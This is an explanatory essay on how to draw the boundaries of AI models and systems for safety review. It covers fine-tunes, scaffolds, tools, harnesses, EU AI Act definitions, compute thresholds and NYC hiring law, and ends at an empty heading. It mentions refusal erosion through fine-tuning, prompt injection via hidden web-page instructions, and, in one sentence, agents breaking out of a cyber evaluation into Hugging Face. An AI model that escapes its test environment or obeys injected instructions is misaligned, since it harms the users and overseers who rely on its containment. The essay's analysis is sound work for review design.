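# Where the boundary of an AI model lies for safety review: fine-tunes, scaffolds, tools and evaluation harnesses

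## The parts of an AI system and the questions a review boundary answers

A safety review of an AI model checks whether the model could cause serious harm and whether the measures against that harm work. Developers run such reviews before a release, regulators require some of them, and banks, hospitals and other customers carry out their own. Each review has to define what it covers, because people rarely use a model by itself. They use a product in which the model is one of many parts, often built by several companies, and they constantly copy, retrain and reconnect those parts. The review boundary separates what a review covers from what it leaves out.

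### One request through an agent

The parts of an AI system are easiest to tell apart while it is running. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, follows a request through Codex CLI, the company's programming assistant that runs on the user's computer. For example, a user might ask it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

A scaffold handles the user's sentence before the AI model does. A scaffold is ordinary software that runs a model as an agent by prompting it repeatedly, managing its memory and passing its requests to tools. It assembles a long text, called the prompt, that contains standing instructions, a list of tools with directions for calling each one, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's sentence. The scaffold then sends the prompt to a server.

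The input text becomes a string of whole numbers, called tokens. The model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and its architecture is the exact specification of the operations to perform on them. Together they determine how the model turns input tokens into output tokens. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI model as its weights and architecture alone, after screening 896 academic papers and reviewing more than 80 regulatory and technical documents. By that definition, a model with 200 billion weights, at two bytes each, is a file of about 400 gigabytes plus directions for using it.

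In this case the model outputs a tool call, which is structured text naming a command that prints the README file. The model cannot run the command, so the scaffold runs it, adds the file's contents to the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the server. The next output may be another tool call, perhaps one that edits the file, and the cycle repeats until the model outputs a plain message to the user. Bolin notes that a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The weights stay the same throughout and store nothing about the conversation. The scaffold provides continuity by resending the history each time, replacing it with a compressed version when it grows too long.

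A tool is any program or service the model can call in this way. Codex comes with a shell for running commands and can search the web. Users can add other services through MCP, a standard for connecting outside tools to agents.

Safeguards, the measures that limit harm from a model, sit in several places along this route. Refusal training changes a model's weights so that it declines harmful requests. Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs are usually separate programs. Whoever operates the service handles monitoring and access limits. Codex adds a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks that a command can reach, but Bolin points out that it covers only the shell that Codex supplies. Tools from MCP servers, such as the weather service in Bolin's sample configuration, must bring their own protections, so a reviewer can't assess them by testing the sandbox.

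The location of a safeguard matters most when someone copies the weights. The copy keeps its refusal training until someone trains it away, but it doesn't include an output filter that runs on the developer's server. Yet companies often sell the weights and filters together as "the model". For example, Sun and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro, which also describes product-level safety filtering.

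Two further terms describe versions of the weights. A checkpoint is a copy saved at one point in training, and a single training run can produce many. A fine-tuned variant is a copy whose weights have been changed by further training, usually on far less data than the original training used. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, that works only with them. Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model because it consists of trained numbers, whereas a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) is not part of the model, however much it changes the output.

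An evaluation harness is software that gives a model test tasks, supplies its environment and budget, and scores the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, which records everything the agent did, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, if an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the grader has to check the database for a reservation. Anthropic also points out that testing "an agent" means testing the model and its scaffold together.

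The vocabulary is inconsistent. Bolin calls the software around the model a "harness". Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that executes them, and says that many of these terms have no agreed definition. The simplest solution is to call all of that software the scaffold and keep "harness" for the software that runs tests.

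### Coverage, responsibility and change

Anyone who draws a review boundary has to decide whether an artefact is covered by a given law, guidance or company framework, who is responsible for reviewing it, and whether a change to it calls for a new review. People arguing about "the model" tend to conflate these three questions. Sun and colleagues want definitions clear enough to settle all three. EU law attaches different duties to models and systems, and they warn that a blurred line between the two leaves some obligations duplicated and others with nobody to carry them out.

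The first two questions can have separate answers even in ordinary software. The appliedAI Institute, which trains companies in the EU's AI rules, describes a recruitment platform with four AI features. One vendor's tool screens résumés, a second company's module analyses video interviews, an assistant built by the employer's own staff drafts interview notes, and another vendor's dashboard shows candidate feedback. One could treat the platform as four systems or, since it serves the single purpose of hiring people, as one. Neither choice settles which of the four parties has to do the work.

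In September 2025 a Shanghai court held the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, criminally responsible for its sexual content, convicting them of producing obscene materials for profit. They had not trained the app's language model, and they argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in it. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked at what the developers had done around the model, including their changes to the system prompt and their configuration of the safety constraints, and did not require proof that the weights had changed.

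Change is the hardest of the three to pin down because so many people can change the system. A developer can retrain the weights, and a customer can rewrite the instructions or add a tool. Bolin mentions that an MCP server can alter its list of tools during a conversation, so an agent may gain a tool after passing review even if nobody has changed the weights or the scaffold's code.

### Model M and seven artefacts

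An invented example makes it possible to hold different rules against the same facts. Developer A trains Model M, which has 200 billion parameters (another word for weights), and publishes the weights for anyone to download. Training took 3×10^25 FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Seven artefacts follow:

1. Model M itself.
2. A variant of M that a hospital supplier has fine-tuned on 200 million tokens of medical text.
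3. An agent from company B, which gives M a browser and the ability to execute code.
4. An internal checkpoint of M at developer A, saved before refusal training.
5. The evaluation harness with which A tests M.
6. A 40-line script, written by an employee, that calls M.
7. A spreadsheet that totals M's test scores.

M itself could give someone real help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Because the weights are open, A cannot withdraw M if a danger is discovered after release, and private copies run without A's filters.

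Fine-tuning the hospital supplier's variant took about 2.4×10^20 FLOP, using the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is only 1/125,000 of the compute used to train M, but the variant's behaviour could still change substantially. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,100 dangerous medical questions, on subjects such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose, and used another AI model to judge the answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the questions, while UltraMedical, a medical fine-tune from the same family, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%. The rate for a different medical fine-tune was 4.8%, so medical training does not always cause such a large increase.

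Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the training data is harmless. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on medical exam questions substantially weakened a model's refusals. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, found that two medical models scored lower than the general models they came from: 4.50 against 5.60 at 8 billion parameters, and 4.85 against 6.40 at 32 billion. Fine-tuning can also do damage that a test of refusals would miss. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) gave models pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographics. A medical fine-tune made biased judgments in 13 of 40 pairs, and its base model did so in 6. Forty pairs are too few to estimate that gap precisely, but the fine-tune also did worse on every other safety measure in the study.

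*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested models as controllers for care robots. Several medical fine-tunes became less safe, but UltraMedical, which did so badly above, consistently improved. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, give one reason to expect such conflicting results: conclusions about fine-tuning can reverse depending on the benchmark and judge, and automated judges are unreliable when a fine-tuned model produces incoherent text. All of these models with a published size are also far smaller than M. So the hospital supplier cannot tell from the literature whether its variant is safer or more dangerous than M. It would have to test the variant on the kind of questions that hospital staff will ask.

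Company B has not changed the weights, but its agent can do things that M alone cannot, such as running a program that deletes a customer's files, or sending private data to a website because a page it opened contained hidden instructions to do so. A chatbot's wrong answer does harm when a person acts on it, whereas an agent's scaffold carries out the action itself, possibly before anyone has read the model's output.

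A's internal checkpoint was never trained to refuse. A thief who copied it, or a malicious employee, would have M's knowledge without having to get around M's refusals. Ordinary use inside the company also carries some risk if staff assume the checkpoint behaves like the released version and connect it to internal systems.

The evaluation harness can mismeasure M. Anthropic gives the example of a task that tells an agent to write a script without saying where to save it, while the grader looks in only one folder. A capable agent that saves the script elsewhere fails. If the task measures a dangerous skill, A takes the score of zero as evidence that the model lacks the skill and releases it. A harness also has to keep the agent inside the test. This failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.

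The script's risk depends on what its 40 lines do. They might send confidential records to M, copy M's answers into a customer database that nobody checks, or even contain a complete agent. The loop that Bolin describes (query the model, run the command, append the result, repeat) fits into 40 lines, so a script's length is a poor guide to its risk.

The spreadsheet has no AI in it. But if its formula stops at row 200 and the last 30 tests, which M failed, are in the rows below, A's managers would approve a release based on a wrong total.

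### Too narrow and too wide

Suppose the boundary includes only M's weights. A tests M by asking it questions, finds the answers acceptable and publishes a report. Company B reads the report, concludes that a review has taken place and ships its agent. Nobody has checked what M does with a browser and a code interpreter, although customers are using that combination. As far as outsiders can tell, real companies are often in B's position. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four. It found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries. The index did not test the agents, and some companies may hold unpublished results, but customers cannot rely on a test that only the seller has seen.

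A narrow boundary around M misses the hospital supplier's variant in the same way. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for detecting and repairing safety damage from fine-tuning, says the developer who did the fine-tuning is best placed to measure that damage. That is plausible, since the supplier knows its data and customers. But being well placed doesn't oblige the supplier to run the test, and A's report on M gives it a convenient reason not to.

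Now suppose A tries to close every gap by giving the same full review to anything that touches M or its test results. The rule covers the employee's script, the spreadsheet and everything like them, say 300 items in all. If A's reviewers can finish 30 full reviews a year, the queue is ten years long. Reviewers would probably reduce each review to a form, and the checkpoint without refusal training would get the same form as the spreadsheet. The appliedAI Institute describes a milder version of this problem, in which companies that define their systems too broadly apply the strictest requirements to more components than necessary and take on a developer's duties for tools they only use.

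Open weights make the wide rule even harder to apply, because A has no list of the variants that other people have made. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) surveyed fine-tunes of small open models on Hugging Face and found coding assistants, cybersecurity models and copies whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. The study typically picked three or four fine-tunes per base model and kept two families for its evaluation, one with nine models and the other with five. This sample leans towards variants with public documentation, and people who remove a model's refusals have little reason to document the work for a reviewer.

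## How laws define AI models, AI systems and ordinary software

Legislators who want companies to review AI first have to distinguish it from other software. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, also has to distinguish AI systems from AI models, because it sets one group of duties for systems and another for a class of models. The Act defines an AI system at length but doesn't define an AI model. Under New York City's law on hiring software, coverage depends mostly on how an employer uses a tool.

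### The EU's definition of an AI system

*Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explains, one by one, the seven elements of the definition in Article 3(1) of the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means, but they show how the European Commission, the EU's executive, reads it.

An AI system must be machine-based, and almost everything a reviewer would look at is. Its makers must also have designed it to operate with some degree of autonomy, though the Commission requires little. A program has enough even if a person types in the input, as long as the program works out an output that nobody specified exactly. Only a system that people operate by hand throughout has too little autonomy.

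The third element, adaptiveness, is the ability to learn while in use. Under the Act a system "may" have this ability, so a system whose weights never change can still be an AI system. A system also needs objectives. A programmer may write them into the code, for example as a score to maximise, or they may be implicit in the training data. The Commission distinguishes these objectives from the intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. An office assistant's objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with its work.

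Inference, the fifth element, is the main one that separates AI systems from ordinary software. The system must infer from its input how to generate its output, and the Commission recognises two families of techniques for doing this. One is machine learning, in which a system learns from data, as Model M did. The other is logic- and knowledge-based methods, in which a program reasons from facts and rules that human experts wrote. Early expert systems for medical diagnosis belong to the second family, so a program can be an AI system even if nobody trained it.

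Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, excludes software that only executes rules written by people. This exclusion is hard to apply because an expert system and a payroll program both run on such rules. On the Commission's reading, the expert system draws conclusions from its rules while the payroll program carries out fixed operations, but a long enough chain of if-then rules could fit either description.

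The last two elements concern outputs, which must be things like predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. Hiring software outputs a recommendation if it suggests a candidate and a manager chooses, but a decision if it applies its own suggestion automatically. Virtual environments include data flows and other software, so a program that only writes to a database can qualify.

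Company B's agent and a simple chatbot built on M both easily meet all seven elements, but meeting them doesn't by itself make a review mandatory. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, which bans some practices, regulates high-risk uses and imposes transparency duties on a few other kinds of system.

### The missing definition of an AI model

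The Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from AI systems. Under Article 3(63), a model is general-purpose if it displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into many downstream products. It doesn't matter how the provider puts the model on the market. According to Recital 97, a model is an essential component of a system but isn't a system on its own, because it needs further components, such as a user interface. M's downloadable weights are therefore a model, and adding a chat interface makes them part of a system.

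But Article 3(63) only identifies which AI models are general-purpose, and the Act doesn't define "AI model" itself. The difference between systems and general-purpose models is outside the scope of the Commission's guidelines on AI systems. According to Sun and colleagues, the separate guidelines that the Commission issued for providers of general-purpose models in July 2025 don't clearly define "AI model" either.

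The gap causes problems when someone changes a model or the software shipped with it. Suppose the hospital supplier leaves M's weights alone and sells its medical training as a small adapter that customers attach to M. The Act provides no way to tell whether the adapter is a model, part of one or an accessory. Or suppose developer A retrains the output filter that it ships with M. Whether A has changed its model depends on whether the filter is part of the model. The Commission's criterion for modifications compares their compute with a third of the original training compute, but this comparison doesn't determine which components belong to the model.

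Model providers' duties also extend beyond the weights. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, and the code of practice for such providers lists input and output filters, staged access and tools for downstream companies among the appropriate measures. Sun and colleagues classify the filters as system components. A provider can therefore use software outside the model to meet a duty that arises from the model. This is sensible safety policy, but it means that a review under the model rules must examine more than the weights.

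### How the terms became blurred

Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, with some definitions counted twice. (Of the academic papers they screened, only 37 made it into the analysis.)

Most official definitions derive from those of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's definitions derive from a textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Some agents in that textbook contain a model in the ordinary sense of the word, a representation of the world. This model helps the agent predict what its actions will do, but it doesn't choose the action.

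A 2019 OECD report kept this idea of a model but assigned the choice of actions to a separate part, the "operational logic", which maps what a system senses to what it does. In 2022 the OECD merged the two under the name "AI model". Its new diagram put the model where the operational logic had been, while its text still described the model as a representation of the environment. A 2024 memorandum gave several descriptions of a model, including a core component of a system, a representation, and any function that turns inputs into outputs.

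The last description fits M better than the textbook's. M's own output is the tool call, so it isn't advising another component that makes the decisions. The OECD could tolerate loose wording because it wasn't assigning duties, and its memorandum deliberately left liability and responsibility aside. The EU's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's, but EU law has to use the same vocabulary to determine who has which duties.

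### Two proposals for a better definition

Sun and colleagues' narrow definition of a model, described earlier, includes the supplier's adapter. They define a system as one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects all the parts. A database can belong only to the system if the software merely searches it for documents to add to the prompt, because it holds data and no trained parameters. Several trained parts that work only in combination make up one model.

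Filters are harder to place because some, such as those that block a list of forbidden words, have no trained parameters, while many others are trained classifiers. Sun and colleagues put trained filters inside the model "in some cases" in their summary table, but treat filters as system components when discussing EU law. Their rule about parts that work only in combination suggests that a classifier that can screen text for any chatbot is a second model within the same system, because it works alone.

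They also leave open whether an agent's tools are part of the system. This is the main question for company B, because hidden instructions in a web page reach M through the browser, and a reviewer who excludes the browser will miss that route.

Sun and colleagues don't want too much to depend on where the boundary lies, as long as an identifiable party bears each duty. They endorse a proposal that the provider of a new model document exactly what it counts as the model. Developer A would then have to state whether M includes the output filter, and company B could see that its downloaded copy lacks one. A could still choose the boundary that suited it, but others would be able to see what it had chosen.

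Besides the AlienChat prosecution, they discuss two privacy disputes. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, finding among other things that OpenAI lacked a proper legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures and user rights, and was later fined €15 million. The order applied to the service, but OpenAI had already trained the weights on personal data, and it didn't say publicly whether it had removed or isolated that data. OpenAI controlled both the service and the weights. If another company had run the service, it could have added every disclosure the authority wanted, but it would have had no control over the weights.

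The other dispute concerned Clearview AI, whose facial recognition software turns photographs from public websites into strings of numbers and compares new faces with them. By 2024 its database held more than 50 billion images. A US settlement restricted access to the database, but Clearview could still sell the recognition algorithm separately. Regulators in the EU, Canada and Australia treated the strings of numbers as biometric data linked to identifiable people. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that differences in privacy law caused most of this difference in treatment, so the case is weak evidence that better definitions would have changed the outcome. It does show that a regulator can restrict one part of a system and leave its owner free to sell another.

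Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, argue that the EU needs a different kind of definition because Article 3(1) establishes what regulators have authority over but gives them little idea of what to examine. They want regulators to concentrate on the parts of an AI product that stay constant even as its other features change. They divide products into decision models, data and interface design, and identify nine issues within those parts that deserve regulators' attention.

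The hospital supplier's variant shows the difference between the two proposals. Sun and colleagues include training data within the scope of the model because it shapes the parameters. Tomić and Štimac treat data as a separate component, which would give a reviewer reason to inspect the supplier's 200 million tokens of medical text as well as test the variant. But their three-way division doesn't specify where M ends and the supplier's product begins, so it does little to help divide the work between the supplier and developer A. A regulator could reasonably use Sun and colleagues' definitions to decide who reviews a component and Tomić and Štimac's list to decide what to look for.

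Tomić and Štimac also worry that the Act's focus on high-risk uses leaves too little oversight of problems such as biased data in consumer products. This concern is even greater for software that does not count as an AI system.

### What the Commission excludes

The Commission published its guidelines in draft on 6 February 2025, as Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act* (2025) reported. The definition had begun to apply four days earlier. The July 2025 version of the guidelines places four groups of software outside the definition.

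| Excluded group | The Commission's examples | Reason for the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Software that improves mathematical optimisation | Machine-learned shortcuts in weather simulations; bandwidth allocation on satellites | It makes established calculations more efficient |
| Basic data processing | Database filters; spreadsheets without AI functions; sales dashboards | It follows fixed instructions and does no learning, reasoning or modelling |
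| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by preset rules | It applies predefined rules and doesn't learn from data |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average | A basic statistical rule performs as well |

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected to the draft the day after it appeared, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The July text gives that complaint considerable support. It excludes the chess program because the program doesn't learn from data, but it also lists search methods and expert systems among the techniques that make software AI, and those needn't learn from data either. Scheduling software that searches through possible timetables could therefore fall under both the exclusion and the list of AI techniques.

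The Commission is also unclear about whether regression models count as AI systems. Linear and logistic regression are standard methods of fitting a formula to data, and companies use them for tasks such as scoring loan applicants. The Commission mentions both in its paragraph on optimisation, in a sentence that could exclude either regression itself or only software that speeds regression up. Its stated reason is that these models infer but don't go beyond basic data processing. But elsewhere the Commission describes basic data processing as involving no learning at any stage, whereas a regression model learns its formula from data.

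Some of the criteria have little to do with risk. According to the Commission, long and established use of a method can indicate that it is only basic data processing, but lenders can use an old method to decide who gets a loan. The exclusion for simple prediction depends on performance, so a company may have to build a crude alternative, such as a plain average, to find out whether its product performs better. If it doesn't, the product is outside the definition, even if a hospital uses it to decide how many nurses to put on a night shift.

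Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act is only meant to identify a technology. The Act weighs the stakes later, when it sorts AI systems by risk, so software that falls outside the definition is never sorted. The Commission says in its guidelines that no exhaustive list of AI systems is possible and that each system needs its own assessment, which leaves a company with a borderline product to make its own judgment.

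### The script and the spreadsheet

In the Model M example, the employee's 40-line script and the spreadsheet of test scores are close to this lower edge.

Taken alone, the script is ordinary software, because a person wrote every step and nothing in it infers anything. M alone is a model, and under recital 97 a model alone is not a system. The script adds an interface that takes in input, passes it to M and delivers M's output to a person or another program. Together they meet the Act's definition of an AI system, with M doing the inferring. The script is therefore part of an AI system, however short it is.

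The spreadsheet could have 50 sheets and 100,000 formulas and still fall outside the definition. Its formulas add up numbers by rules that a person wrote, so it belongs with the spreadsheets that the Commission classes as basic data processing. (Bank guidance on model risk also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic.) Holding AI test scores rather than rainfall figures doesn't make it an AI system. The classification changes if somebody adds a column that sends each failed test to M and asks how serious the failure was. The file then contains AI functions, and the part that calls M is classified the same way as the script.

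Neither classification determines how carefully anyone should check the artefact. A script that uses M to tidy up meeting notes is part of an AI system for which the Act probably imposes no duties. The spreadsheet isn't AI, but its faulty total, described earlier, could lead A's managers to release a dangerous model.

### New York City's test for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool in the city without a bias audit and the required notices to candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. Under the definition reproduced by the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel, the tool must derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. That is broader than the EU's list because it includes the regression models that the Commission may have excluded. The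 tool must also produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, and the employer must use that output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in an employment decision.

The law then exempts some software, giving calculators, spreadsheets, databases, firewalls and junk email filters as examples. These tools are exempt only if they meet two conditions. They must not automate, support, substantially assist or replace discretionary decisions, and they must not materially affect people. A spreadsheet that lists interview times meets both conditions, but one that combines test results into a ranking of applicants meets neither, so it isn't exempt. It may still fall outside the law if it doesn't meet some other part of the definition.

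The two laws treat junk email filters differently. The Commission uses a spam filter as its first example of an AI system that learned from labelled data, while New York lists junk email filters as exempt. The Commission considers how the filter was developed, and New York considers how it affects people. The New York exemption would therefore be hard to defend if an employer's filter started discarding emails from job applicants, even though the software was unchanged.

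*§ 5-300 Definitions*, published by American Legal Publishing, sets out a city rule that narrows the law further. An employer "substantially assists or replaces" discretion in only three situations: it relies solely on the tool's output, it gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or it uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a résumé scorer's output 60% of the weight and the interview 40% is therefore covered. Another employer that buys the same scorer but reverses the percentages is not covered, unless it lets the score overrule people's conclusions. Neither an applicant nor an auditor who has only the software can tell which employer the law covers.

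### When employers decide for themselves

Employers decide whether their own tools meet this test, and *Null Compliance* (2024) reports how much outsiders could find out about those decisions. Over about two weeks in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators searched the websites and online job pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Only 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

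The study doesn't show mass disobedience, because the researchers could count the employers that complied but couldn't tell how many of the others broke the law. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, might not have heard of the law, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have an audit that it won't publish. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing report doesn't show whether an employer broke the law because nobody outside the company knows whether the law applies.

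The study has other limits. The sample came largely from employers of Cornell University graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants. When Consumer Reports wrote to employers on the researchers' behalf, two more audit reports turned up.

Those letters also produced the most direct evidence on coverage. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some may have been right, and 26 replies are too few to represent the whole sample. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city, which the law allows. Another published an audit but insisted in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

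Employers have a financial reason to decide that they are exempt. The law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be, but a published audit can help someone suing under federal discrimination law. In federal practice, a selection rate for one group below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group is a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 80%. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This would explain the favourable figures, although the researchers say their data can't prove it.

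The city has struggled with the same lack of information. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that the city's enforcement department had trouble identifying violations, particularly when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post audits. The department mostly waited for complaints, but applicants can't complain about being scored by software if they don't know it happened. The law could instead require employers that claim an exemption to file a short statement of what their tool does and how much weight they give it, so that an inspector could check the claim against their hiring records.

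## When a fine-tuned model counts as a new model

The hospital supplier's medical variant of Model M is an AI model by any sensible definition, and a general-purpose one if it can still do most of what M does. EU law puts the duties for such models on the provider, which could be developer A, which did almost all the training, or the supplier, which trained it on the last 200 million tokens. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the AI Act doesn't address who is responsible for a fine-tuned model or what kind of modification creates a new one. The European Commission and the legislatures of California and New York have all tried to fill this gap by measuring the amount of computation used in training.

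### The one-third criterion

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start from the position that most modifications don't make anyone a provider. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. (Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that only the most advanced models could cause.)

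A small company would struggle to prove that it had or hadn't made a significant change, so the Commission adds an indicative criterion that needs only arithmetic. The modifier becomes a provider if its modification takes more than one-third of the compute that went into training the original model. For ordinary large language models the Commission accepts the estimate used earlier for the hospital variant: compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens. By that formula, M's 3×10^25 FLOP imply 25 trillion training tokens. The comparison then looks like this:

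- Training M: 6 × 200 billion × 25 trillion = 3×10^25 FLOP
- One-third of that: 10^25 FLOP
- Fine-tuning the hospital variant: 6 × 200 billion × 200 million = 2.4×10^20 FLOP

The supplier falls short of the threshold by a factor of about 42,000. To reach it, the supplier would have to train M on 8.3 trillion tokens, probably more medical text than anyone could collect.

M and its variant have the same number of parameters, so that number cancels out and the criterion compares amounts of training text. The Commission intended this because training on each token takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed compute threshold would therefore apply to people who fine-tune large models sooner than to people who make the same change to a small one.

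The modifier often doesn't know how much compute the original developer used. If it can't estimate the figure either, the Commission substitutes one-third of a legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is 10^25 FLOP, above which the Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced. For any other general-purpose model, it is 10^23 FLOP. M is in the first group, so the cutoff for a supplier without A's figures would be about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, or 2.8 trillion tokens. This is a third of the cutoff based on A's actual compute. Oddly, a company that trained M on 5 trillion more tokens would therefore be a provider if it couldn't estimate A's compute, but not if A had published the figure.

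For a model with systemic risk, the Commission counts the compute spent generating private synthetic training data, including data the developer discarded. Suppose M wrote the supplier's medical text, and the supplier kept one draft in ten. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so writing 2 billion tokens adds 8×10^20 FLOP, which is more than the fine-tuning used. The threshold is still almost 10,000 times the supplier's total. The Commission doesn't count compute spent on evaluations or on training a separate reward model to score M's answers. Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so two companies estimating honestly could reach different conclusions about a model near the threshold.

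It isn't clear how firmly the Commission will hold to the one-third criterion, and neither its guidelines nor its FAQ on them is binding. In the guidelines, exceeding one-third is only an indication that a change is significant, so the Commission could act on a smaller modification with large effects. In the FAQ, however, it tells companies that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed one-third. A company that read the FAQ would reasonably conclude that a small fine-tune won't bring it under the model rules, however much it changes the model's behaviour.

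### What a modifier takes on

When a fine-tuned model counts as new, the modifier's duties depend heavily on the original model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the modifier of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document its own changes (but not the whole model), adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. A modifier from outside the EU also needs a representative there. Open-source releases are exempt from some of these duties.

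The burden is much heavier with M. If company C trains M on another 9 trillion tokens, the Commission presumes that C's version is itself a model with systemic risk. C must notify the Commission within two weeks, run evaluations, assess and reduce the systemic risk, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. C may argue that its version poses no systemic risk, but the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. C can't rely on its safeguards to make that case, because the Commission's view is that safeguards manage the risk but don't change the model's classification.

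The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The guidelines specify that the higher figure applies.

### Training by the original developer

The one-third criterion doesn't apply to developer A. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the first long stage in which it learns from general data. Anything that A, or a contractor working on A's behalf, does to M after that belongs to the same lifecycle and never creates a new model, whether it happens before or after release. The medical variant would therefore still be M if A had made it.

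A's duties continue throughout M's lifecycle. A has to keep the documentation up to date and assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. A's later training also adds to M's total compute, so a model that started below 10^25 FLOP can cross that line through post-training. Its developer has to watch for this and notify the Commission. However, the lifecycle rule sets no fixed point at which a new review must start. A and the Commission have to agree on what counts as a key decision, whereas a rule that treated each major version as a new model would at least require a new review for each one.

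The rule also affects the compliance deadline for older models. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission says this deadline applies throughout a model's lifecycle. A developer that keeps improving a model from early 2025 can therefore claim the later deadline for versions it trained in 2026, as long as it doesn't start a new large pre-training run.

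Some cases don't fit neatly into either category. The supplier might fine-tune M through A's online service, choosing the data while A keeps the weights. The Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification, so A might have to treat the variant as its own. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is even harder to classify. The Commission cites it as one reason a model's boundaries are hard to draw, but doesn't say clearly whether a small model that A distils from M is still M.

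The Commission revised some of this guidance during 2025. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a developer's modifications to its own model could create a new one under the draft. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* put the draft threshold for modifiers at around 3×10^21 FLOP, far lower than the final one. The hospital variant would still have been below that threshold by a factor of about 12, but a supplier fine-tuning on 3 billion tokens of medical text would have been a provider.

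The Commission has probably not revised the final text since then. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but these dates are more likely to be mistakes than signs of a new version. The content it describes matches the 2025 text, and the Commission's Danish download page, *Retningslinjer for omfanget af forpligtelser for udbydere af AI-modeller til almen brug* (2025), gives the publication date as 18 July 2025. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology requires it, and it expects more modifiers to cross the threshold as fine-tuning grows.

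### Adding up compute in California and New York

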